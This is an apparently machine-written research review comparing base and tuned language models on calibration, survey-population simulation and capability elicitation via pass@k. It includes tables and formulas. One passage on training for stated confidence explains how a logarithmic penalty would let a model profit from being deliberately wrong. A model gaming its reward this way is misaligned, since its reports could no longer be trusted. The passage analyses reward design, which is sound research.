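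*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) on MMLU. It tested each tuned model with and without its chat template, to separate the template's effect from that of tuning. Without the template, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7.

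Individual models varied widely around the average. Without the template, ECE rose by 32 points for the smallest Gemma but only 2 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the median rise was about 10. Someone working with a particular assistant should therefore measure its calibration rather than assume it matches the average.

They then tried other ways of getting a confidence. This table shows the ECE for each, averaged over the six pairs.

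| Source of the confidence | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The base models did better on every row, but their stated confidence was far worse than their token probabilities. The last three rows come from a hard test in which the model had to rate all four options separately. Since three of the four are wrong, a model that gave 90% every time would have an ECE of 0.65. The tuned models' stated percentages weren't much better.

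Part of the overconfidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the assistant's message to the user's, the tuned models' P(True) for the same answer fell by an average of 16 points. ECE fell by 10 points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 26 with confidence expressed in words. This is an easy way to improve calibration for researchers who have only an assistant to work with.

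It is less clear which stage of post-training harms calibration. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so on Nakkiran and colleagues' theory it needn't make calibration worse. They compared a Mistral base model with two tuned versions and found that the one with only supervised fine-tuning was much better calibrated than the one that also had DPO. But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning alone could seriously harm calibration. On exam questions in 42 languages, it raised the ECE of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 0.05 to 0.32 with one dataset and to 0.19 with another. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.07 with either dataset. Mistral 7B's calibration got slightly worse on this test and slightly better on a harder one.

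A likely explanation is that the loss encourages calibration only on the training text. Fine-tuning demonstrations mostly show one confident answer per question, so a model can match them well and still become overconfident on an exam. Results with label smoothing, which trains the model to put a little probability on other tokens instead of all of it on one, support this explanation. With label smoothing, Gemma 2's ECE after fine-tuning on the first dataset was 0.04 instead of 0.32, with almost no change in accuracy.

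### Where a base model's calibration fails

Calibration is relative to a set of questions, and the argument from the loss covers only questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. If 30% of the pages that answer a question repeat a myth, pretraining pushes the model to give the myth a probability of 30%, even though it is false. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came with post-training. The question format also matters, since Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA when their models could see the lettered options before answering.

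A calibrated model can also produce many falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. It proves that a calibrated model will invent such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in training, even if the training data contains no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that this is unavoidable only for base models, because a tuned model can learn to say that it doesn't know. Calibration is therefore no reason for a researcher who needs true statements to prefer the base model.

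Base models are often less accurate than assistants, and their probabilities reflect uncertainty about their own answers. If a base model assigns 60% probability to the right answer and the assistant gets the question right nearly every time, we can learn little about the assistant from the 60%.

Calibration can also worsen as text gets longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of generated text with the models' loss on human text, which should match if the model's uncertainty is right. Over longer generations, the entropy per step rose and the quality fell. Models with 70 billion parameters drifted at about the same rate as models with 0.5 billion. Good calibration on one-sentence answers therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on a simulated conversation or a long agent transcript.

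Finally, a model's spread of answers can change when the question is reworded. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu et al., 2025) compared taking six samples from one wording of a question with spreading them over six paraphrases. Using paraphrases made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones (measured by AUROC) without lowering accuracy. Apart from writing the paraphrases, this takes little more work than ordinary sampling.

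### Recalibrating an assistant

If an assistant's confidences are systematically wrong, a researcher may be able to correct them instead of using a base model. The simplest correction is to raise the temperature when computing the probabilities. At a temperature of 2.5, a split of 99 to 1 becomes about 86 to 14. Kadavath and colleagues found that this one setting largely corrected the calibration of an early RLHF model on three different tests, but they warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature can't fix.

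A more flexible method, isotonic regression, uses questions with known answers to estimate the accuracy at each confidence level. *BAS* (2026) applied it to five models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and cut their ECE from 60–90% to low single digits. But the method only changes the confidence values, not their order. If an assistant gives 95% confidence for right and wrong answers alike, the corrected number will be its overall accuracy, which gives a good ECE but doesn't help find mistakes.

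Both corrections need labelled questions similar to the ones the researcher cares about. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the base model when there are no labels. The assistant writes an answer, the base model reads it, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. Across five datasets and three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this cut the average ECE from 0.37 to 0.16. Asking the assistants for their confidence gave an average ECE of 0.29.

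The results varied a lot between datasets. For the Llama assistant, ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.03 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.53 to 0.30 on SQuAD. A base model's token probabilities can still be off by an average of 30 percentage points on ordinary factual questions. Averaging over tokens is also a rough measure, because it mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

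With labels from the same dataset, temperature scaling beat the base model on all five datasets for this assistant. Its ECE averaged 0.06 on the four free-text datasets, compared with 0.19 for scoring by the base model. Tan and colleagues stress that temperature scaling transfers badly, and its ECE rose by about 0.09 on average when they fitted the temperature on one dataset and used it on another. That rise would still leave its free-text average at about 0.15, below the base model's. On these numbers, a few hundred labelled questions on a related subject may improve calibration more than access to the base model would.

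Tan and colleagues also trained a linear map from the assistant's last layer to the base model's, and recovered most of the improvement without running the base model on each new answer. This suggests that post-training leaves much of the information about uncertainty in place and changes how the model uses it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this view. It found directions in base models' internal activity that track confidence. In all three model families tested, adding these directions to the tuned versions' activity changed the confidence those models stated.

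Evidence is mixed on whether a model's stated confidence is a better measure of uncertainty than its token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT stated confidences that were better calibrated than their token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests on newer open models, stated confidence was much worse than token probabilities. The models and tests differ, and rating four given options is a stranger task than rating one's own answer, so neither result settles which measure is better for current assistants.

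Training can reward good stated confidence directly. Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer and a confidence *q*, and used the reward

R = y − (q − y)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. The choice of penalty matters. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, an honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model could gain by being wrong on purpose.

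Training started from the Qwen2.5-7B base model and used questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. The last two columns give averages over six other datasets.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere (%) | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
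| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

This is the strongest evidence for the assistant. The extra reward barely reduced accuracy, and the trained model's stated confidence was far better calibrated than the base model's, even on new kinds of question. But the experiment also used stated confidence for the base model, its weakest measure of uncertainty, so it doesn't show that the trained model is better calibrated than a base model's token probabilities or the agreement among its answers. The trained model's ECE on other datasets was also still high, at 0.21.

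Later work has found a weakness in this kind of training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can only reward confidences the model produces, so a model that never outputs 30% can't learn which answers warrant it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidences on programming tasks clustered on a few values even after training meant to calibrate them, and that right and wrong answers shared those values. Its own method, which doesn't train the confidence as sampled text, had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared.

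### Choosing a measure

For multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for the answer letters are the natural choice, with a few worked examples in the prompt. They take little compute to read and have the best record. For short factual answers in free text, a researcher can sample from the base model at a temperature of 1 and group the answers by meaning. This method has the broadest support, though drawing fifty samples per question takes a lot of compute. Both methods describe what the base model learned, so they suit studies of pretraining.

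A researcher who wants to know whether an assistant's answers are right should start with labelled questions and a simple correction to the assistant's confidence. If there are no labels but the matching base model is available, scoring the answers with that model is a reasonable substitute. AUROC or the Brier score is a better guide than ECE for deciding which answers a person should check, because the ranking of the answers matters most.

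On problems that need long reasoning, the base model has little advantage. The agreement among its answers understates its accuracy, and the token probabilities of a final answer are also misleading. Damani and colleagues observed that a model has usually reached its answer during the reasoning, so the probability is close to 100% by the time it writes the answer down. Stated confidence trained for calibration looks more promising for these problems. It is also the right measure for studying how assistants affect their users, who never see the probabilities.

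Nakkiran and colleagues' result covers only a model's confidence in its most common answer. A model could correctly put 60% of its probability on one answer and still divide the other 40% wrongly, and they argue that calibration over every answer at once is too much to expect. This makes little difference when a question has one correct answer, but it matters when researchers need the whole distribution, for example to estimate how opinion divides in a population.

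## Do base models simulate human populations better?

Alignment researchers could use a simulated population to see where people disagree about how an assistant should behave before paying for a survey. The simulation could also stand in for the raters who compare answers in preference training, and show how often they would disagree. Policymakers might use one to see how different groups would react to a new rule. Much of the appeal is the low cost. Kang puts the price of a human participant at $18 to $61 an hour on commercial platforms, and a simulated one at about two cents.

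A researcher can use a language model to predict a population's answers in two ways. In emulation, the model answers as one person after another, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the researcher asks the model what share of the population would give each answer.

There is a theoretical reason to expect base models to be better at emulation. Kang describes a base model as a mixture of the people who wrote its training text:

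P(reply | context) = Σ P(reply | author, context) · P(author | context), summed over possible authors

A prompt that mentions a farm in Iowa changes which authors a base model is likely to imitate. Kang argues that post-training narrows the range of authors to those who sound like helpful assistants. But the argument assumes that the training text represents the population. People who write a lot online aren't a random sample of voters, so even a base model that predicted its training text perfectly could be wrong about public opinion.

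### Measuring the error

Suppose a survey asks people to rate their household's finances as excellent, good, fair or poor. The table shows the real answers and four attempts to predict them.

| | Excellent | Good | Fair | Poor | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Simulation A | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Simulation B | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
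| Even guess | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Same answer every time | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the real shares *H* and the simulated shares *M*:

TVD = ½ Σ |H(i) − M(i)|

It equals the share of simulated people who would have to change their answer to match the real ones. In both simulations that is a tenth. But simulation A only moved those people from "excellent" to "good", while simulation B moved them all the way to "poor". Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps each person has to move. To calculate it, a program adds up the shares from the first option onwards and sums the gaps between the two running totals:

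W = Σₖ |Σᵢ≤ₖ (H(i) − M(i))|

Always giving the most common answer has the largest error on both measures, yet it is the best way to guess what one person said. It would be right 40% of the time, compared with 30% for guesses drawn from the real shares. A test of individual predictions therefore scores a mode-collapsed model above one that reproduces the real shares.

Sampling a limited number of answers also adds some noise. With a hundred answers, even a perfect simulation of these people would have an average total variation distance of about 0.07.

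### Silicon samples and backstories

In 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, a base model, the background of each participant in a real study and had it complete the same tasks as that person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) credits this work with launching the idea of the "silicon sample" and showing that such prompts can reproduce broad patterns in US political surveys.

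The same year, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of respondents to Pew Research Center surveys. The models matched some demographic groups better than others, and base models came closer to the public's distribution of answers than tuned ones. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues later compared aligned and unaligned versions of six open models in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (2025). Kang cites their work as evidence that base models stay closer to human behaviour.

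Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised a serious objection to such results in 2024, when they found that models' survey answers depend on the order and labels of the options. Suppose a model gives option A half of its probability whatever option A is. The simulated public then looks prosperous if the list starts with "excellent" and poor if the researcher reverses the list, because the survey is measuring the model's preference for a letter. Researchers can reduce the problem by averaging over many orders, or avoid it by asking an open question.

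Another difficulty is making a base model stay in character as a particular person. Moon and colleagues' 2024 method, which became a chapter of Kang's dissertation, uses life stories. The researchers prompt a base model with an open request such as "Tell me about yourself" and collect thousands of first-person backstories. They then ask each simulated person about age, income, education and so on, which gives a probability for every trait. To match the simulated people to real respondents, they score each pairing by multiplying the probabilities of the real person's traits:

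w = Π P(simulated trait = real trait)

A backstory that is 60% likely to belong to someone over 65 and 80% likely to belong to a woman would score 0.48 as a match for a woman over 65. One version of the method picks the highest-scoring backstory for each respondent and can reuse backstories. The other uses each backstory at most once and maximizes the total score. The researchers then put the chosen backstory before the survey questions.

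On three Pew surveys, base models prompted with backstories came closer to the real distributions of answers than base models prompted with a list of traits or a short biography, and their answers were more consistent with one another. This is good evidence for backstories, but it doesn't show whether using a base model helps, because only the prompts differed. To test that, researchers need to compare base models with the assistants tuned from them.

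### Emulation and estimation in matched pairs

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three matched pairs on both tasks, using 59 four-option questions from a September 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality. They simulated the whole sample and six groups within it: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and upper-income people.

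For emulation, the base models continued an interview transcript that stopped just before the participant's answer. To simulate a Democrat, the researchers added an earlier exchange in which the participant claimed to be one. They told the assistants to answer as a Democrat, or to reflect the full range of American opinion when simulating the whole sample. These prompts didn't include the answer options. Each model gave a hundred free-text answers per question, and another language model sorted them into the four options. For estimation, the prompts included the options, and the models gave a percentage for each. The researchers took one estimate from each assistant and averaged several from each base model, because the base models' completions varied more.

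The table shows the errors, averaged over all seven conditions. Lower is better.

| Model | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, total variation | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B assistant | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B assistant | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
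| Olmo 3 32B base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B assistant | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Even guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base model was better at emulation in every pair and every condition, on both measures. The assistants were generally better at estimation, although the 7-billion-parameter pair was nearly tied. Mode collapse explains the assistants' poor emulation. Even with their temperature raised to 1.5 to encourage variety, the assistants gave answers that were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers, measured by shared pairs of neighbouring words.

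Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the distance between each pair of the six groups, for real people and for each model. Base models shrank these distances to about 70% of their real size, while assistants roughly doubled them. An assistant playing a Republican seems to give the most typically Republican answer every time, whereas real Republicans often disagree with each other.

The base models also ranked the distances between groups more accurately. Their rank correlations with the real distances were 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the assistants. But in the 32-billion-parameter pair, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.61 for the base model and 0.59 for the assistant. The base models probably shrank group differences more than the 70% figure suggests, because sampling noise alone makes two groups look different. Two samples of a hundred answers from the distribution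 in the first table would differ by about 0.09 on average.

### How good is the better emulator?

Assistants are easy to beat at emulation. On total variation, they did worse than a guess spread evenly across the answer options in all 21 comparisons (three models in seven conditions). The base models beat the even guess in only 11 of the 21. All three beat it for Democrats and the very liberal, but none did for Republicans or the very conservative. This is partly because real Democrats' answers were further from even, which made the even guess easier to beat. On Wasserstein distance, the base models did much better, beating the even guess in 20 of 21 comparisons. They often chose the wrong option, but usually one close to the right one.

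Direct estimates from Claude Opus 4.6 and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo assistant had lower error than any base model's emulation on both measures. A researcher who only needs percentages should therefore ask a good assistant for them. Some of this accuracy may come from memorization, since Pew published the results years before developers trained these models. If so, estimates for new questions would be less accurate.

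The emulation errors also include mistakes in sorting the answers. The sorting model's labels matched a researcher's on 74% of 200 answers, and 13% to 21% of the base models' responses were unusable. Discarding those responses would bias the result if people with certain views tend to ramble. The base versions of Olmo 3 had already seen instruction data, so a truly untuned model might have emulated people better. Nobody outside the companies that make the largest assistants can test whether the base models behind them would do better.

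### Questions that divide people

*SimBench* covers far more ground than one survey on economics. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. Some questions ask for opinions, and others ask people to choose between gambles, resolve moral dilemmas or label a piece of text, which resembles a rater's job. They tested 45 models and scored each by how much it improved on an even guess *U*:

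S = 100 · (1 − TVD(H, M) / TVD(H, U))

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even guess scores 0. Simulation A in the first table would score 50. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people's answers are perfectly even.)

The best model, the assistant Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9, and its tuned version scored 19.8. The Qwen2.5 72B base model scored 13.3, and the assistant version scored 27.6. Tuning often hurt smaller models, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant scored −21.4, far worse than guessing.

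In 13 matched pairs of base and tuned models, Hu and colleagues found that the effect of tuning depended on how much people disagreed, which the averages don't show. They sorted the questions by the entropy of people's answers, scaled so that 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means an even split. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models did better. For a question with four options, a split of 55, 25, 15 and 5% has an entropy of 0.8, so the base models have an advantage only on questions where opinion is really divided. Those are often the questions that matter most to someone studying disagreement over values.

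Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing effects of tuning. They estimate a gain of 6.5 points that doesn't depend on entropy, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and a loss of 1.7 points because tuned models spread their answers too little.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters but had the assistants state percentages. Each method suits its kind of model, but the comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the method. Second, a prediction spread evenly across the options does well when people are evenly divided. Because of how the benchmark averages its scores, such a prediction scores above 0 on the most divided questions and below 0 where people agree. Some of the base models' lead may therefore come from predicting near-even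 splits on every question.

The top five models, all assistants, did very badly on questionnaires about manipulative personality traits and belief in conspiracies, often worse than an even guess. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training stops models from imitating such people. This would be a problem for a researcher who wants to know how a manipulative user would respond. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly when it could think before answering.

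### Facts about populations

A simulated population has to match the real one in more than opinions. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested how accurately models reproduce statistics about Americans' lives, using ten sources such as the census, health surveys and arrest statistics. One question is whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana. A score of 100 means the model's probabilities are statistically indistinguishable from the real rates. A score of 0 means they are no better than giving every answer equal probability or, on the harder yes-or-no tasks, always giving the more common answer.

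On 94 tasks that combined two to five traits, such as age, sex and income, the tuned models scored at least as well as their base versions in all five families compared. But all the models did poorly. On a subset of those tasks, giving the national average for every group would have scored 46, higher than any model tested, including GPT-4.1.

This is evidence against the idea that pretraining on human text automatically teaches a model how common things are among people, probably because people don't write about their lives in proportion to what happens in them. People who have never used cocaine, for example, rarely say so. Plečko and colleagues also tried text with the right proportions. They fine-tuned two assistants on 2,500 short stories about individuals drawn from a drug-use survey, then did the same with a health survey. The gains were small and inconsistent, and some scores fell.

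The test is also less favourable to emulation than an interview would be. A question about "a person aged 16" doesn't specify who is answering, so a base model may be predicting the answer that would appear on a web page rather than what a sixteen-year-old would report. Still, the test gives a researcher who wants accurate rates of behaviour no reason to prefer a base model.

### When the simulation has to produce text

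Someone who wants to read how people explain their views, or see how they would react in a conversation, needs more than percentages. Kang compared seven matched pairs by having each model read the start of a real conversation and write the next human message. The conversations came from Reddit, two collections of chats with AI assistants, and two sets of dialogues in which people worked on tasks such as planning a trip.

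One of Kang's tests compares a model's loss on human text with its loss on its own text. The two should be about equal if the model matches people well. On Reddit, the Qwen3 14B base model had an average loss of 2.59 per token on human messages and 3.05 on its own, so its writing was somewhat more random than people's. The tuned version had a loss of 4.45 on human messages and 1.19 on its own. Its loss on human messages is equivalent to choosing each token from about 86 equally likely options, compared with about 13 for the base model.

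The assistants also revealed more per message than real people did. In the trip-planning dialogues, each simulated user had a private list of preferences. Real people revealed about 0.9 preferences per message and base models 0.9 to 1.2, while the assistants revealed 2.8 to 6.6. One assistant answered a greeting by asking for places with outdoor seating.

The base models didn't match people better on every measure. Kang also labelled the purpose of each message, such as making a request or giving information, and compared how often people and models wrote each kind. The tuned version of Qwen2.5 14B matched people better than its base version did on single messages, and about equally well on sequences.

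Kang proposes an improvement called a tandem model, in which the base model writes several candidate messages and an assistant chooses one. The assistant can't rewrite the messages, so it can't make their wording uniform, as it might if it revised the base model's drafts. In the task-oriented dialogues, the tandem model matched human sequences of three messages more closely than any model alone, and on Reddit it kept nearly all of the base model's variety. The same method might make the later turns of an audit more realistic.

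### Training a model on human responses

A third option is to fine-tune a model on the answers of real people. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with the World Values Survey in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. For each question and country, they trained the model to minimize the KL divergence between its probabilities for the option letters and the real shares of respondents who chose each option. They then tested seven models on questions and countries that weren't in the training data. This table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over the tests. The score measures similarity, and 1 is a perfect match.

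| | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned, random country in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.599 |
| Not fine-tuned, correct country | 0.765 | 0.613 |
| Fine-tuned, random country | 0.787 | 0.786 |
| Fine-tuned, correct country | 0.812 | 0.823 |

Before fine-tuning, the base model did far better than the assistant, but naming the correct country made almost no difference to its score. It seems to have captured reasonably well how survey answers are usually distributed, but little about how countries differ. After fine-tuning, the assistant did slightly better. For simulated users, by contrast, a base model remained the better starting point even after extensive training. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model that only has to output four probabilities doesn't need to sound like a person.

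Most of the improvement was on questions the model had already seen, asked about new countries. On new questions, fine-tuning raised the base model's score by only 0.01 to 0.02.

Hu and colleagues tested another specialized model, Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments. It scored 8.5 on *SimBench*, better than the 70-billion-parameter base model but worse than the ordinary assistant, which scored 16.6. Centaur did relatively well on questions that divide people, while the assistant did relatively well on questions where people agree.

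More data has helped since then. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, fine-tuned an open model on more than 12 million published answer distributions from about 40 countries. Given the national result for a question, the model predicts how a group, such as women over 60, departs from it. On the kinds of surveys it was trained on, it got the direction of these departures right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model based on each group's past departures. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, given the same information and a few examples, scored 83% and 81%, too close to the fine-tuned model's score to establish a difference. On questions with entirely new wording, both Claude models were clearly more accurate than the fine-tuned model.

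Imam founded the company that sells the model and hasn't released the weights or training data, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The method also needs a national result to start from, so somebody must already have asked the question or have another estimate.

Imam's test of a planned metro closure shows why that starting point matters. When the model started from a conventional transport estimate, it predicted that 11.8% of affected riders would change their behaviour. Without that estimate, it predicted 45%, and the figure barely depended on how long the delays were. The closure hasn't happened yet, so nobody knows which prediction is closer, but a planner who had only the second could make an expensive mistake.

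### Checking a simulation against real people

A simulation first has to predict better than simpler methods. Chen and colleagues compared four assistants with simple predictors built from real survey data, including a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics. No assistant predicted individuals' answers better than the best of these predictors, and on questions about values in 63 countries, the assistants were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The study didn't include base models, which would need to pass the same test. For a survey that runs every few years, the last round is another good comparison. On a set of recent results, Imam's model was less accurate than assuming that each group still differed from the national figure by as much as before.

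Simulated answers can match overall percentages but be badly wrong about groups, so group differences need a separate check. In the US data that Chen and colleagues used, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but in the simulated answers it explained up to 67%. When they used the simulations to choose which group to target, the choice was wrong in at least half of the cases. Larger assistants were no better. A base model would be more likely to make the opposite error and miss a real difference.

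The amount of checking needed depends on the purpose. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) agrees that better prompts and fine-tuning can be useful for exploration, but points out that these methods don't formally guarantee a correct answer.

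A researcher who needs a dependable estimate can use a small human sample to correct the simulation. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people and 62% of them support a rule. The researcher also surveys 400 randomly chosen people and simulates the same 400. If 50% support the rule in the survey and 60% do in the simulation, the simulation overstates support by 10 points for those 400 people, so the corrected estimate is 52%.

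This removes the systematic error, but the result is precise only if the simulated answers correlate with the real ones person by person. If they are unrelated, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is worse than the 2.5 points from the 400 real answers alone. Since the assistants in Chen and colleagues' study predicted individuals no better than simple demographic predictors did, those predictors might be just as useful here.

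Simulated conversations need a different check because they don't produce a single percentage to compare. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trains assistants with different simulated users and measures how well each assistant then works with real people. This tests the simulators for their intended use, but requires a full training run for each simulator.

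Some simulations produce results that researchers can't check against human data. Kang took pairs of published experiments in which people divided money with members of their own or the opposing political party. The experiments in each pair differed in year, wording and participants, so Kang simulated all eight combinations to separate the three effects. Human results exist for only two of the eight. Matching those two is some support for the method, but to trust the other six, a researcher has to assume that the model responds to a change of year or wording as people would have.

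## Can a base model reveal what a tuned model is capable of?

A survey simulation depends on how often a base model gives each answer. But someone testing a model's capabilities may care about an answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts, because later training could make it appear every time. If a base model occasionally writes a working attack on a bank's software, its developer would want to know before turning it into an assistant.

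A capability can be present, elicitable or reliable. It is present if the model ever succeeds without help. It is elicitable if someone can find a prompt, a sampling method or a little training that makes success common enough to be useful. It is reliable if the model succeeds nearly every time in ordinary use. To test for presence, researchers have to limit the number of attempts, because with unlimited attempts even a generator of random characters would eventually produce a correct proof.

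### Counting successes over many attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Researchers usually draw a larger number of samples, *n*, and count the correct ones, *c*. The estimate is then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* samples that contain no correct answer. With 20 samples, 2 of them correct, and *k* = 5, there are 15,504 possible groups, and 8,568 of them miss both correct answers. Pass@5 is therefore about 0.45.

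If a model has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the same formula as for red-team prompts.

| Chance per attempt | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | ~100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so which of two models scores higher can depend on *k*. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving each problem. The first model scores 50% at any *k*, while the second rises from 10% at *k* = 1 to nearly 100% at *k* = 256.

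### A fixed prompt instead of tuning

Early evidence that base models can do more than they usually show came from prompting. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the assistant Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 requests and checked how highly the base model ranked each token the assistant chose. The assistant's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or part of refusals and safety warnings. Lin and colleagues took this to support the view that tuning mainly teaches a base model how an assistant talks.

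The URIAL method was an attempt to get the same style from a prompt. One fixed prompt, about 1,000 tokens long, goes before every request. It describes a helpful, honest assistant and gives three example exchanges. In one, the assistant answers a question about renewable energy with a friendly numbered list. In another, it declines to help a user torture a friend who stole money and suggests going to the police.

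GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table shows the averages Lin and colleagues report.

| Model | Base, simple template | Base, URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

This is good evidence that the base models already had most of the knowledge these answers needed. But several of the ratings favor the style shown in the examples, and few of the requests needed long reasoning. It is also easy to read too much into the token counts, because the base model was continuing text that the assistant had already steered.

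A later experiment shows that training can nearly double a model's accuracy by changing few of its tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning (RL) to Qwen3-4B-Base and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions, but used the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", with no other change, raised it to 13.2%.

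### Base models overtake their RL-trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lets models solve new problems. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

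In one experiment, they trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

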